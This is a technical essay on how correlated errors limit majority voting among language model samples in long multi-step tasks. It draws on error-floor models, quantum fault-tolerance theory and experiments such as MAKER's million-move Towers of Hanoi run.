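Let Φ(x) be the probability that a number from this bell curve is below x, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of that function. A vote is right if its score is at most Φ⁻¹(p), which makes its overall accuracy p. On a step with difficulty W = w, a vote is right with probability

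Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ w)/√(1 − ρ))

With unlimited votes, the majority is wrong if this probability is below one half. Φ is below one half when its argument is negative, so the majority is wrong when w is greater than Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ. The probability that W is that large is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

This is the error floor, the error rate that remains however many votes are added. In this model it equals h, the share of steps hard enough to be majority-wrong.

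The table gives the floor for latent correlations of 0.58 and 0.9. Li and Hai estimated an average of about 0.58 between models from different families, and found a correlation closer to 0.9 for repeated samples of one model.

| Error of one vote | Latent correlation | Error floor | 1,000 steps, one vote | 1,000 steps, unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.58 | 13% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
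| 0.1% | 0.58 | 0.0025% | 37% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.056% | 37% | 57% |

At a latent correlation of 0.58, voting removes a third of the errors when a single vote is wrong 20% of the time, but more than 97% of them when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. At the 20% error rate, most votes on a step are wrong once its difficulty is 1.1 standard deviations above average. At 0.1%, the difficulty has to be about four standard deviations above average, which is very rare on a bell curve. If the Gaussian model holds, voting is much more useful for steps the AI model already does well.

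*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that even the best possible rule for combining votes can't lower this floor when all the votes have the same accuracy and latent correlation, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Unlimited votes would show what share of them favours each answer, but not whether most of them are wrong on that step.

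The latent correlation differs from the plain correlation r between right-or-wrong results. A latent correlation of 0.58 corresponds to a plain correlation of about 0.35 at a 20% error rate, but only about 0.08 at a 0.1% error rate. Using the plain value in the floor formula makes voting look better than it is. In the 20% case, it would give a floor of 8% instead of 13%.

Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of an analysis of 67 models and 330 mathematics problems. With the plain correlation, the Gaussian model predicted that all the models would fail on 0.16% of problems. Using the latent correlation raised the prediction to 2.1%, and fitting a separate correlation for every pair of models gave 2.3%. In fact, all the models failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. The count is small, but the lower end of the rate's 95% confidence interval, 3.0%, is still above both corrected predictions.

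Chen's explanation is that some questions make every model fail at once, which a bell curve can't represent. In Chen's common-shock model, all the AI models fail together on a small share of questions and make independent errors on the rest. The choice between the Gaussian and common-shock models matters for long chains. Suppose one vote is wrong 0.1% of the time and the plain correlation is 0.08. The Gaussian model gives a floor of 0.0025%, and a 1,000-step chain succeeds 98% of the time. With the same error rate and correlation, the common-shock model gives a floor of about 0.008%, and the chain succeeds 92% of the time. The Gaussian floors for very accurate AI models are therefore probably too low, since they depend on the far end of the curve, where there is little data.

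### Correlation between steps

All these correlations are between votes on the same step. Errors can also be correlated between steps, so that an error on one step of a chain makes errors on its other steps more likely. This might happen if some tasks are in a field the model knows poorly. Correlation between votes limits how far voting can reduce the error rate at a step, whereas correlation between steps leaves the average error rate unchanged but affects how many chains are free of errors.

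Suppose that 0.1% of steps are still wrong after voting. If the errors fall at random, 37% of 1,000-step chains have none. If instead one chain in ten has an error rate of 1% and the rest have no errors, the average is still 0.1%, but at least 90% of chains are free of errors. Bunching helps because one error is enough to make a chain fail, so more errors in the same chain do no further harm. In general, if the error rate e varies between chains, the average chance that a chain of n steps has no errors, (1 − e)ⁿ, is at least as high as it would be if every chain had the average error rate. Errors can also be spread more evenly than chance. If every 1,000-step chain had exactly one wrong step, the average would again be 0.1%, but no chain would succeed.

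The per-step error rate already reflects bunching, because it is conditional on the earlier steps. In the example with nine good chains in ten, the rate starts at 0.1% and falls towards zero as the bad chains drop out. Compounding the average error rate over 1,000 steps would leave out this fall.

The cap from majority-wrong steps changes in the same way. If those steps are concentrated in a tenth of tasks, nearly all other tasks can succeed, but a task in that tenth will fail almost every time, so rerunning the whole chain does little good. Knowing beforehand which tasks these are would help more.

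### Which correlations fault-tolerance theorems allow

Quantum computing has the most developed theory of computing with unreliable parts. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (Spencer, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the parts of today's machines fail about once in 1,000 to 10,000 operations, while large computations may need error rates of one in a billion or less. Error correction spreads each piece of information over many physical parts. The threshold theorem guarantees that adding more parts can make a computation of any length reliable if the physical error rate is below a certain value.

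Some versions of the theorem allow correlated errors. Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill describe one such condition, called local stochastic noise, in *Accuracy threshold for postselected quantum computation*. For any s places in the computation, the probability that all of them fail, whatever happens elsewhere, must be at most εˢ, where ε is the strength of the noise. Independent failures with probability ε meet this condition, but so do many correlated ones. For example, a noise strength of 1% allows two parts to always fail together once in 10,000 runs, because 1% squared is 1 in 10,000. The theorem also allows an adversary to coordinate what goes wrong at the faulty places.

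The condition is useful because it still holds after repeated encoding. Fault-tolerant designs build blocks out of parts and larger blocks out of those blocks, and the failures of neighbouring blocks can be correlated even if the parts fail independently. *An Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (2009) shows that if the parts meet the condition, the blocks do too, so the same argument applies at every level. *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Good qLDPC Codes* (2025) uses the condition to prove a threshold for a newer family of codes.

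A cause common to all copies violates this condition. Suppose every copy fails together on 0.1% of steps. The condition then requires εˢ to be at least 0.1% for any number of copies s, so ε must be at least 10% for three copies, 50% for ten, and 93% for a hundred. As the number of copies grows, the required noise strength ε approaches 100%, far above any threshold. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee, and adding copies can't bring the error rate below 0.1%.

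For samples from one model, the probability that s votes on the same step are all wrong is the average of θˢ over steps, where θ is a step's difficulty. This average stays below εˢ for every s only if practically no step has a difficulty above ε. The condition therefore limits how difficult the hardest steps can be, and a low average error rate isn't enough to meet it.

Errors with a shared cause have limited the benefit of redundancy in experiments with quantum hardware. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), researchers at Google tested a repetition code, which protects one bit by storing it in many copies. Adding copies stopped lowering the error rate at about one in 10 billion per cycle. The failures that remained in the largest codes came from bursts of errors that hit groups of neighbouring parts about once an hour.

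The harm from such bursts depends on how far they raise the error rate. *Resilience of the surface code to error bursts* (2024) finds that a widely used code tolerates rare, brief bursts if the error rate during a burst stays below a threshold. *Rare Events and Griffiths Phases in Topological Quantum Error Correction* (2024) studies events that raise the error rate across an entire related code. If the raised rate is above the code's normal threshold, the code no longer has a threshold, and making it larger no longer guarantees reliability. In voting between two answers, the counterpart is a hard step that raises every vote's error rate above one half.

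The difference between copies and steps appears in quantum computing too. *Resilience to time-correlated noise in quantum computation* (2016) uses a weaker condition that limits only simultaneous failures. The same part may fail repeatedly, as it would with a manufacturing defect, as long as many parts rarely fail at once.

Schemes that detect errors and start again need stricter limits on correlation than schemes that correct them. Aliferis and colleagues explain this with an adversary that controls which faults take effect. If two particular faults together escape detection, the adversary lets them through whenever both occur, with probability ε². In every other run that has a fault, it makes sure that the fault is detected, so that the run is thrown away. The only other runs that survive have no faults at all, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ᴸ for L operations. The chance that an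 accepted run is wrong is therefore

ε²/(ε² + (1 − ε)ᴸ)

At a noise strength of 1%, more than half of the accepted runs are wrong once a run has about 920 operations. No adversary chooses an agent's errors, but the same selection can occur if the agent discards every run that fails a check. As the chain gets longer, fewer runs are free of errors, and a larger share of the accepted runs contain errors the checks can't detect.

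## How often models make the same mistake

How much voting helps depends on how often models make the same mistake. Li and Hai measured this in July 2026 for 28 models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models judged 1,557 items in four tasks: whether evidence supports a claim, whether a worked solution to a school mathematics problem is correct, whether a short program works, and whether an answer is true or a popular misconception. About half the mathematics solutions and programs contained a single planted error. Each model had to answer with one word, approve or reject. It judged every item once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes across all models.

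### Repeated samples of one model

The latent correlation between samples from the same model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Between open models from different families, it averaged about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones.

A majority vote among three samples of one model therefore barely helped, reducing Li and Hai's measure of loss by 0.001 on average. This loss is the share of good items rejected plus the share of bad items accepted, with a weight for how serious a false acceptance is. For comparison, a model that is wrong on 20% of good items and 20% of bad ones has a loss of 0.40 with equal weights, and a vote among three copies with independent errors would cut that to about 0.21.

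One-word answers leave samples little room to differ, because only one random draw matters. If a model gives "reject" a probability of 95% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises that probability to 98.5%, and two samples then agree 97% of the time.

The samples could still have differed despite the median of 1.00, because the estimate reaches its upper limit whenever one sample makes all of the other's errors, even if it also makes a few more. Li and Hai couldn't estimate correlations for models that approved fewer than 5% or more than 95% of the good or bad items. Their figures therefore leave out models that were right more than 95% of the time, although a long chain needs steps at least that reliable.

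The correlations predicted results on new items from the same tasks. Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations on the odd-numbered items, then predicted the loss of committees of three to nine votes on the even-numbered ones. They did this for every rule of the form "accept if at least k members approve". The predictions accounted for 96.7% of the variation in the actual losses, compared with 84.0% for predictions that assumed independence. Choosing k to minimize the loss, instead of using a simple majority, reduced the loss by about 20% in committees that included different models, but by only 2% in committees of three samples from one model.

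When votes are correlated, a unanimous vote can also be less convincing than a near-unanimous one. Li and Hai give an example with nine voters who each approve 75% of good items and 25% of bad ones. If votes on bad items are more strongly correlated than votes on good items, approval by all nine is weaker evidence that an item is good than approval by only eight. This happens because voters who mistakenly approve a bad item tend to do so together, while a good item often gets at least one vote against it.

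Increasing the number of models from 3 to 25 reduced the loss in three of the four tasks, by 21% in fact-checking, 13% in code review and 11% in judging truthfulness. It raised the loss by 3% in mathematics, where many of the smaller models scored close to chance.

### What changes when models reason first

Agents usually reason before they act, so tests that use one-word verdicts may overstate the correlation between an agent's samples. In an appendix, Li and Hai report that they had five models recheck 200 claims with step-by-step reasoning. On false claims, the latent correlation between samples of one model fell from 1.00 to 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.98). The latent correlation between different models that reasoned about the same task was 0.38.

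Voting still helps little when samples have a correlation of 0.80. By the error-floor formula, unlimited votes would reduce a 20% error rate only to 17% at that correlation, but to 9% at a correlation of 0.38.

Reasoning also seemed to make different models less alike, at least among the smaller ones. Among eleven open models, the correlation on bad items fell in all four tasks, by 0.13 to 0.36. Part of that drop arose because the pairs of models Li and Hai could measure with reasoning differed from those they could measure without it. For pairs they could measure both ways, the drop was 0.08 to 0.19 and was statistically clear only for fact-checking and truthfulness. The eight commercial models showed no clear change, but the test could reliably detect only changes larger than about 0.2.

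By contrast, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that reasoning makes errors more consistent across repeated samples from a model with fixed parameters. The two results may be compatible. Li and Hai started from a correlation of 1.00, which could only fall. Reasoning might also remove many scattered errors and leave the repeated ones, so that the model makes fewer errors but a larger share of them are repeated.

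*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* describes two earlier experiments in which agreement among a model's samples could be a poor sign that its answer was right. Tan and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen samples per question and looked for questions on which all fifteen gave the same wrong answer. Larger models made such errors at least as often as smaller ones. A standard detector, which flags an answer when the samples differ in meaning, scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples but only 0.46 on these shared errors. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Ding (2026) drew fifty samples per question. When more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a graduate-level science question, the model was wrong 48% of the time.

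### The claim that random seeds make errors independent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a task into small actions and takes five votes on each, or up to thirteen when the votes are divided. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions from models that are each wrong 5% of the time. Its proof assumes that errors are independent if each model call uses a different random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws.

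A different seed changes which tokens the software draws, but not the probabilities it draws from. If a wrong answer has a 99% probability, nearly every seed will produce it.

Patel and colleagues' own measurements contradict the assumption. They found an error correlation of 0.42 between samples of one model, 0.18 after they varied the temperature, and 0.08 between model families. These are plain correlations, so they look much smaller than Li and Hai's latent ones. At a 5% error rate, they correspond to latent correlations of about 0.76, 0.46 and 0.26 under the Gaussian model. The last is near the low end of what Li and Hai found for models from different families, where 90% of estimates fell between 0.24 and 0.85.

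Even a correlation of 0.08 is far too high for the claimed reliability. Patel and colleagues analyse correlation with a simple mixture. With probability r, all the votes are copies of one another and are wrong with probability e. Otherwise they are independent, and the majority is wrong with probability q. The error rate of the vote is then

(1 − r)q + re

For thirteen votes at a 5% error rate, q is about one in a million. With r at 0.08, the term r × e alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times the reported rate. In this model, five votes should leave an error rate of about 0.5%, but Patel and colleagues report 0.11%, which is close to what independent errors would give.

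Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. They reach this figure through an algebra mistake. Their formula gives 1 − r, the share of cases in which the votes must be independent, instead of the correlation r. Solved correctly for thirteen votes, the equation allows a correlation of only about 0.00005. With the eleven votes used in their example, the system would miss the target even if errors were independent. The mixture is only one form of correlation, and others can do less harm, but Patel and colleagues rely on it. They also acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the agents share.

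### The same wrong answer from different models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong option on an average of 60% of the questions that both missed. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues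 knew of no public information that linked the two models.

When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate overall. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the fitted rate was about 74%. Having the same developer added only about two percentage points.

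Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that models are converging in the errors they make, but agreement can rise with accuracy even if the models' shared mistakes stay the same. Suppose that 10% of four-option questions contain a trap that leads every model to the same wrong option. Two weak models also each miss 40% of the other questions, independently and with random wrong choices. They give the same answer on 61% of the questions they both get wrong. Two stronger models fall for the same traps but each miss only 5% of the other questions, and their agreement rises to 99%. The stronger pair gives the same wrong answer less often, on 10% of all questions instead of 15%, but its agreement rate is higher because the two models rarely both miss a question without a trap.

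Kim and colleagues note that their measure doesn't account for some questions being harder than others, or for some wrong answers being closer to the right one and so more attractive to accurate models. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because accurate models would all choose the right answer and the key would mark it wrong.

In the trap example, the stronger models make fewer errors, but voting would correct a smaller share of the errors they do make.

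### Questions that every model gets wrong

The 67 models in Chen's study all failed on 5.2% of one set of open-ended mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by the fitted Gaussian model. On a harder set, they all failed on 4.4% of problems (13 of 298). In competitive programming, 18 models all failed on 7.9% of problems, about three times the predicted rate. The 7.9% is only 5 of 63 problems, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.6% to 17.6%.

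The prediction gets worse as the group grows. It is exact for two models because it is fitted to pairs. When Chen drew random groups of increasing size from the 67 models, the actual rate in mathematics rose steadily from 1.0 to 2.5 times the predicted rate.

Error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often three models all fail together, and they leave far more undetermined in a large group. With 67 models, they give 2,279 equations for the probabilities of more than 10²⁰ patterns of right and wrong answers. A Gaussian or common-shock model fills in the rest by assuming how the models' errors depend on each other.

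The format of a question also affects how often every model gets it wrong. Chen gave 52 models multiple-choice graduate-level science questions, and each of the 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, every model failed on ten of them, or 12.7%. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

Guessing explains much of this difference. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong would be about one in three million. Without options, a model that doesn't know the answer has almost no chance of guessing it. The difference may also come partly from questions that became ambiguous without their options, or from errors by the panel of five language models that graded the free answers. An agent's steps usually look more like open questions than multiple-choice ones, so benchmarks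 with fixed options may overstate the chance that at least one model in a group will be right.

The co-failure rate limits every method that picks one of the models' answers. In the first mathematics set, the best single model solved 83.6% of the problems, and at least one model solved 94.8%. A perfect selector would score 11.2 percentage points higher than the best model, but would still miss the 5.2% of problems that no model solved.

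### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A majority vote can be wrong on many questions that at least one model answers correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models once each on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%.

The models' accuracy ranged from 58% to 90.5% and averaged about 75%. Fifteen independent voters, each 75% accurate, would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. Most of the gap between 98% and 84.3% must therefore come from models failing on the same questions, not from the weaker models alone.

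All 15 models missed the same five questions. If their errors were independent and occurred at the measured rates, they would all miss the same question less than once in a billion questions. The benchmark paper examines the ten hardest questions for causes. Two referred to a resolution that the prompt did not include, and one depended on a court ruling from after the models' training data ended. Two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, but the models tended to choose a specific option. One had a drafting error, an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Shared failures on a benchmark can therefore come from missing information or bad questions as well as from what the models learned.

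### Why these figures can't be compared directly

The four studies count different events.

| Measure | What it counts | Result | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent correlation | How closely two votes' hidden scores move together | Median of 1.00 for one model, about 0.6 across families | 0 |
| Agreement when both err | Share of jointly missed questions with the same wrong option | 60% and 42% | 33% and 13%, with random wrong choices |
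| Co-failure rate | Share of questions that every model misses | 5.2% in mathematics, 7.9% in code | Practically 0 |
| Majority error | Share of questions that the vote gets wrong | 15.7% in Colombian law | About 2% |

The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Two models could give the same wrong answer every time they both err, yet both err on only one question in a million. On a task with two possible answers, such as approve or reject, the rate is always 100% because there is only one wrong answer.

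Correlation leaves out which wrong answers the models give. It treats two models as failing together even if their answers differ, although scattered wrong answers do much less harm in a plurality vote. What a given correlation implies also depends on the error rates. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives the relationship for two models with error rates a and b and a plain correlation r:

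P(both wrong) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If the correlation r between two models' errors is 0.4 and each model is wrong on 20% of questions, both are wrong on 10.4%, which is 2.6 times the rate for independent errors. If each is wrong on 1% of questions, both are wrong on 0.41%, which is 41 times the independent rate.

Adding a model to the group can only lower the co-failure rate or leave it unchanged, so a rate for 67 models isn't comparable with one for 18. The rate also doesn't measure how the models split on the other questions. In the Colombian test, all the models failed on the same 1.6% of questions, but the majority was wrong on nearly ten times as many. The directly relevant figure for voting is the majority's error rate on the steps of the actual task.

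### Slips and mistaken beliefs

Repeated samples don't always fail together. In Meyerson and colleagues' Towers of Hanoi task, errors rarely fell on the same step twice. This is probably because a model following a clear rule mostly makes slips, such as miscopying a digit or losing its place. A slip depends on an unlucky draw of tokens, so the next sample will probably get the step right or go wrong in another way. Errors are more likely to repeat when the model has learned something false, because its probabilities then favour the wrong answer every time. They can also repeat when an instruction is ambiguous and the model consistently favours the wrong reading.

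Experiments on predicting votes give an example of a model repeating a mistaken belief. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave two models profiles of real American voters and asked how each person had voted in a presidential election. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about 82% to 85% of the time. At a temperature of 0.7, it gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters. If its errors had been independent, it would have given five identical answers for fewer than half of them. A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave five identical answers for 84% to 90% of voters.

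Some of this repetition is unavoidable. When two people with the same profile vote differently, a model that always names the more likely candidate will be wrong about one of them every time. But both models also erred in a consistent direction, exaggerating the difference between men's and women's votes, usually by a factor of two to three or more. When Qi and colleagues gave Claude a profile containing only a gender, it named the same candidate in all 20 repetitions for each gender.

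Taking a majority of five runs didn't measurably reduce the largest error for any racial group. Leaving gender out of the full profile helped more, reducing Claude's largest error for a gender group by 42% and Llama's by 22%. One would expect this if the error came from how the model used the information, since the model uses it the same way in each run.

The other results fit the explanation. Li and Hai found the highest correlations for one-word verdicts, which leave almost no room for slips. The correlation between samples fell when models reasoned step by step, which adds many random draws. In the Colombian test, models that lacked a document or a recent ruling failed together.

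But errors can cluster even when a task has clear rules. Modular arithmetic has exact rules, yet Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of wrong samples varied sharply from one point in a chain to another. Some calculations are apparently more error-prone than others. Mathematics and programming also have clear standards of correctness, but all of Chen's models failed on the same few percent of problems. In these fields, the difficulty is often finding a method, which a model may be unable to do however carefully it works.

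The evidence for the distinction is suggestive but indirect, because none of these studies sorted errors into slips and mistaken beliefs and measured how often each repeated. The tasks also differ in their models, difficulty and answer formats, any of which could affect the correlation. A more direct test would keep the model and questions fixed and add the missing fact or a clearer instruction to the prompt. If the explanation is right, most repeated errors should disappear, while scattered errors should remain about as common.

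## Voting on very small steps

An agent can vote on single steps or on longer pieces of work. For example, it could ask the model for 100 steps in one reply and then compare whole replies. But two replies count as the same answer only if they match at every step, so the amount of computation voting takes depends heavily on how many steps each vote covers.

### Why long answers rarely match

Under the compounding formula, a block of m steps is entirely correct with probability pᵐ if each step is correct with probability p. Long blocks are therefore rarely correct, and incorrect ones seldom match each other because each can go wrong at a different step.

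Meyerson and colleagues calculate what this does to the cost of first-to-ahead-by-k voting. They assume that the right block's strongest rival has one particular step wrong and all the others right, which happens with probability (1 − p)pᵐ⁻¹. The right block is more likely than this rival by a factor of p/(1 − p), the same as for a single step, so the required lead k hardly changes with block length. But the two blocks together receive only a share

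pᵐ + (1 − p)pᵐ⁻¹ = pᵐ⁻¹

of the samples. The rest scatter over blocks with other mistakes and don't help to decide the vote. The agent therefore needs 1/pᵐ⁻¹ samples on average for each useful vote. If a reply costs as much as the number of steps in it, a chain of n steps costs about

nk / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1))

single-step calls. When the agent votes on single steps, m is 1 and the cost grows as n log n, because k grows with the logarithm of n. With longer blocks, the cost grows exponentially with m. The table shows how many times more a chain costs with blocks than with single steps, for the same required lead.

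| Steps per vote | 99% accuracy per step | 99.9% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | more than 10⁴³ | 22,000 |

Voting on blocks of steps takes little more compute than voting on single steps until a typical block contains about one error. For a model that is wrong on one step in 1,000, voting on blocks of 100 steps would take about 10% more. If per-step accuracy doesn't depend on block length, voting on single steps is essential only for models that make errors often. In practice, accuracy often falls in longer blocks because a model becomes less reliable as its earlier output fills the context, which is another reason to keep blocks short.

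### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested single-step voting in November 2025 with a system called MAKER. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In an earlier benchmark Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading models could usually write out the solution for up to five or six disks, or 31 to 63 moves. With more disks, their success rate dropped to zero.

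Each MAKER call makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. Under the strategy, if the previous move did not involve disk 1, the smallest, the model should move disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, and the position that wins the vote goes into the next prompt. No prompt includes the game's history, so the context is as short at the millionth step as at the first.

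The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without reasoning at length first. It had the lowest projected cost for the whole run among the commercial models, although OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors per step and gpt-4.1-nano cost less per token. Meyerson and colleagues estimated its error rate on a sample of steps, then chose a lead of three votes to give at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. By their formula, a lead of three reaches that target if no more than about one vote in 275 is wrong.

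The first vote on each step was drawn at temperature 0 and the others at 0.1. If a token has an 80% probability at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, the alternative is chosen about once in a million draws at 0.1. But a 55% to 45% split becomes 88% to 12%, so samples can still diverge where two tokens are nearly tied. A reply of several hundred tokens probably contains a number of these near-ties.

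MAKER also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, including any whose position did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Meyerson and colleagues call these problems red flags. Their early tests suggested that a model that breaks the format has often become confused earlier in the reply, so they drew a new sample instead of repairing the reply.

The run completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. After the third vote, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, so nearly all of the cost came from the first three votes on each step. A simpler rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes would also have made no errors on the same votes. One perfect run is weak evidence of how often such runs would succeed, but its votes show how errors were distributed across a million steps.

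### Errors that fell on the same step

Meyerson and colleagues let replies run to 2,048 tokens for the first two votes on every step so that they could examine the long replies their method discards. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. But long replies were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate.

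Discarding long or badly formatted replies had a larger effect on shared errors. If every step had been equally hard, both of the first two votes would have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and it fell when the software discarded both. These replies must therefore have clustered on particular steps, where a second sample was likely to be wrong too.

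At step 539,011, the strategy called for the only legal move without disk 1. The model misread disk 2 as free to move, although disk 1 lay on top of it, and found three legal moves instead of one, which contradicted the strategy. It rechecked the rules and the position several times, then chose a wrong move. It hit the 2,048-token limit before it had finished writing the new position, so either red flag would have caught this reply.

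Step 10,241 was more dangerous because the model's misreading caused no contradiction. MAKER needed 18 votes to decide it, more than for any other step. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top. The second peg held only disk 13, and the third peg's list was 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. The top disks were 13 and 2, so the right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the two wrong answers, the model took the first number in the third peg's list as its top disk.

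| Answer | Disk read as top of third peg | Move | New list for third peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 2 onto 13 | 14, 11, 10, … 3 |
| Wrong, version 1 | 14 | 13 onto 14 | 13, 14, 11, … 2 |
| Wrong, version 2 | 14 | 13 onto 14 | 14, 11, 10, … 2, 13 |

With 14 as the top disk, exactly one move seemed legal, as expected under the strategy, so the mistake produced no contradiction that could have prompted a recheck. Both replies were short enough and well formatted. In both, the model read the first peg correctly, taking the last number in its list as the top disk. The prompt may have contributed to the mistake, since it showed the order of the lists only through an example.

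The two wrong answers contained the same move, but the model added disk 13 at different ends of the list. MAKER compared both moves and positions exactly, so it counted them as different answers. This helped the right answer by splitting the votes for the wrong move. When voting stopped, the right answer led the next answer by three votes. If these three answers received all 18 votes, the right one had eight, nine or ten, and the wrong ones shared the rest. Had MAKER compared only the moves, the right answer would not yet have had a lead of three, and might have been behind. It could still have won later, because its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples.

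Both wrong positions also broke the rules of the puzzle by leaving a larger disk above a smaller one. MAKER checked that every disk was present but not that the disks were in order. Adding a one-line check of the order would have rejected both answers without a vote.

### What the puzzle made easy

Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi to see whether a system built from model calls could keep going. They wanted a task that could grow to any length, with a known right answer at every step. They agree that a short program can solve the puzzle perfectly without a language model, and say that solving it was never the aim. They also defend requiring zero errors, although many real tasks tolerate a few, because this forces designers to deal with rare kinds of error that they might otherwise ignore.

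Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy in the prompt, to separate carrying out a plan from inventing one. They note that models most often suggest this same strategy when asked for one. The experiment therefore shows that a system can follow a given plan for a million steps, but not whether a model could find such a plan for a less familiar task.

The most important objection for voting is that the steps in the Towers of Hanoi are all about equally hard. A step the model got wrong more often than right would have ended the run. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few steps had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and that a single such step could make their method fail on another task.

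*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such a task in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The puzzle starts with n red and n blue checkers at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them, and the player has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, each call received the strategy and the current position and made one move, and an answer needed a lead of three votes to win. The test did not use red flags. The table shows how often two OpenAI models solved the whole puzzle.

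| Checkers per colour | Moves | o4-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | – |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | – |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% |
| 14 | 224 | – | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | – | 0% |
| 16 | 288 | – | 96% |
| 17 | 323 | – | 0% |

The number of moves can't explain these results, because GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the 288-move puzzle but never the 255-move one. Most steps had almost no errors. But in the 255-move puzzle, GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time on a few steps, and o4-mini had such steps in puzzles with 12 or more checkers per colour. When either model made an error, it had usually chosen the right move but written down the new board incorrectly. On its hardest steps, o4-mini left out one checker from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 added one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest, but did not test, that numbering the checkers might help, since the models track the numbered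 disks in the Towers of Hanoi much better.

Their results also show that the smallest step isn't always the best unit. When they asked GPT-5.2 for eight moves at a time in the 255-move puzzle, it got the hardest step right 50% of the time if it started at that step, 74% if it started one step earlier, and every time if it started two steps earlier. Their own method, LEAD, accepts a step immediately if all the single-step votes agree. If they disagree, the model writes eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before, and LEAD then takes a vote among these longer replies on the disputed step. LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers per colour from 0% to 76%, using nearly five times as many tokens as single-step voting. It can still fail on a hard step if the single-step votes all give the same wrong answer, because it then accepts that answer without looking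 ahead.

### Letting the system choose its own steps

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version of MAKER that splits up tasks automatically, and tested it on multiplying two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. A model first proposes ways to divide the problem into two simpler ones and combine their answers. Other model calls vote on the proposals. The system then divides each smaller problem in the same way, down to a fixed depth, solves the smallest ones directly, and votes on the answers as it combines them.

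For a setting k, the system draws 2k − 1 candidates at each stage, and the first to receive k votes wins. All calls used gpt-4.1-mini. As k increased, the system reached a perfect score on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers, better than a single agent on both.

Here model calls judged the candidates and voted, instead of code counting identical answers. This lets the system compare plans that exact matching can't, but it brings back von Neumann's problem of a voter that can fail. If the judges all prefer the same bad plan, more judges won't help. Multiplication also divides into parts that anyone can state completely, such as two numbers to multiply. Meyerson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and say that a general system would have to handle steps of different kinds and difficulty, as well as failures in matching answers. They leave open which important problems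 can't be divided into small steps.

### When a handoff loses information

In the Towers of Hanoi, the next call needs only the positions of the 20 disks and the previous move. But in research or programming, the next agent usually gets a summary, which may leave out something important.

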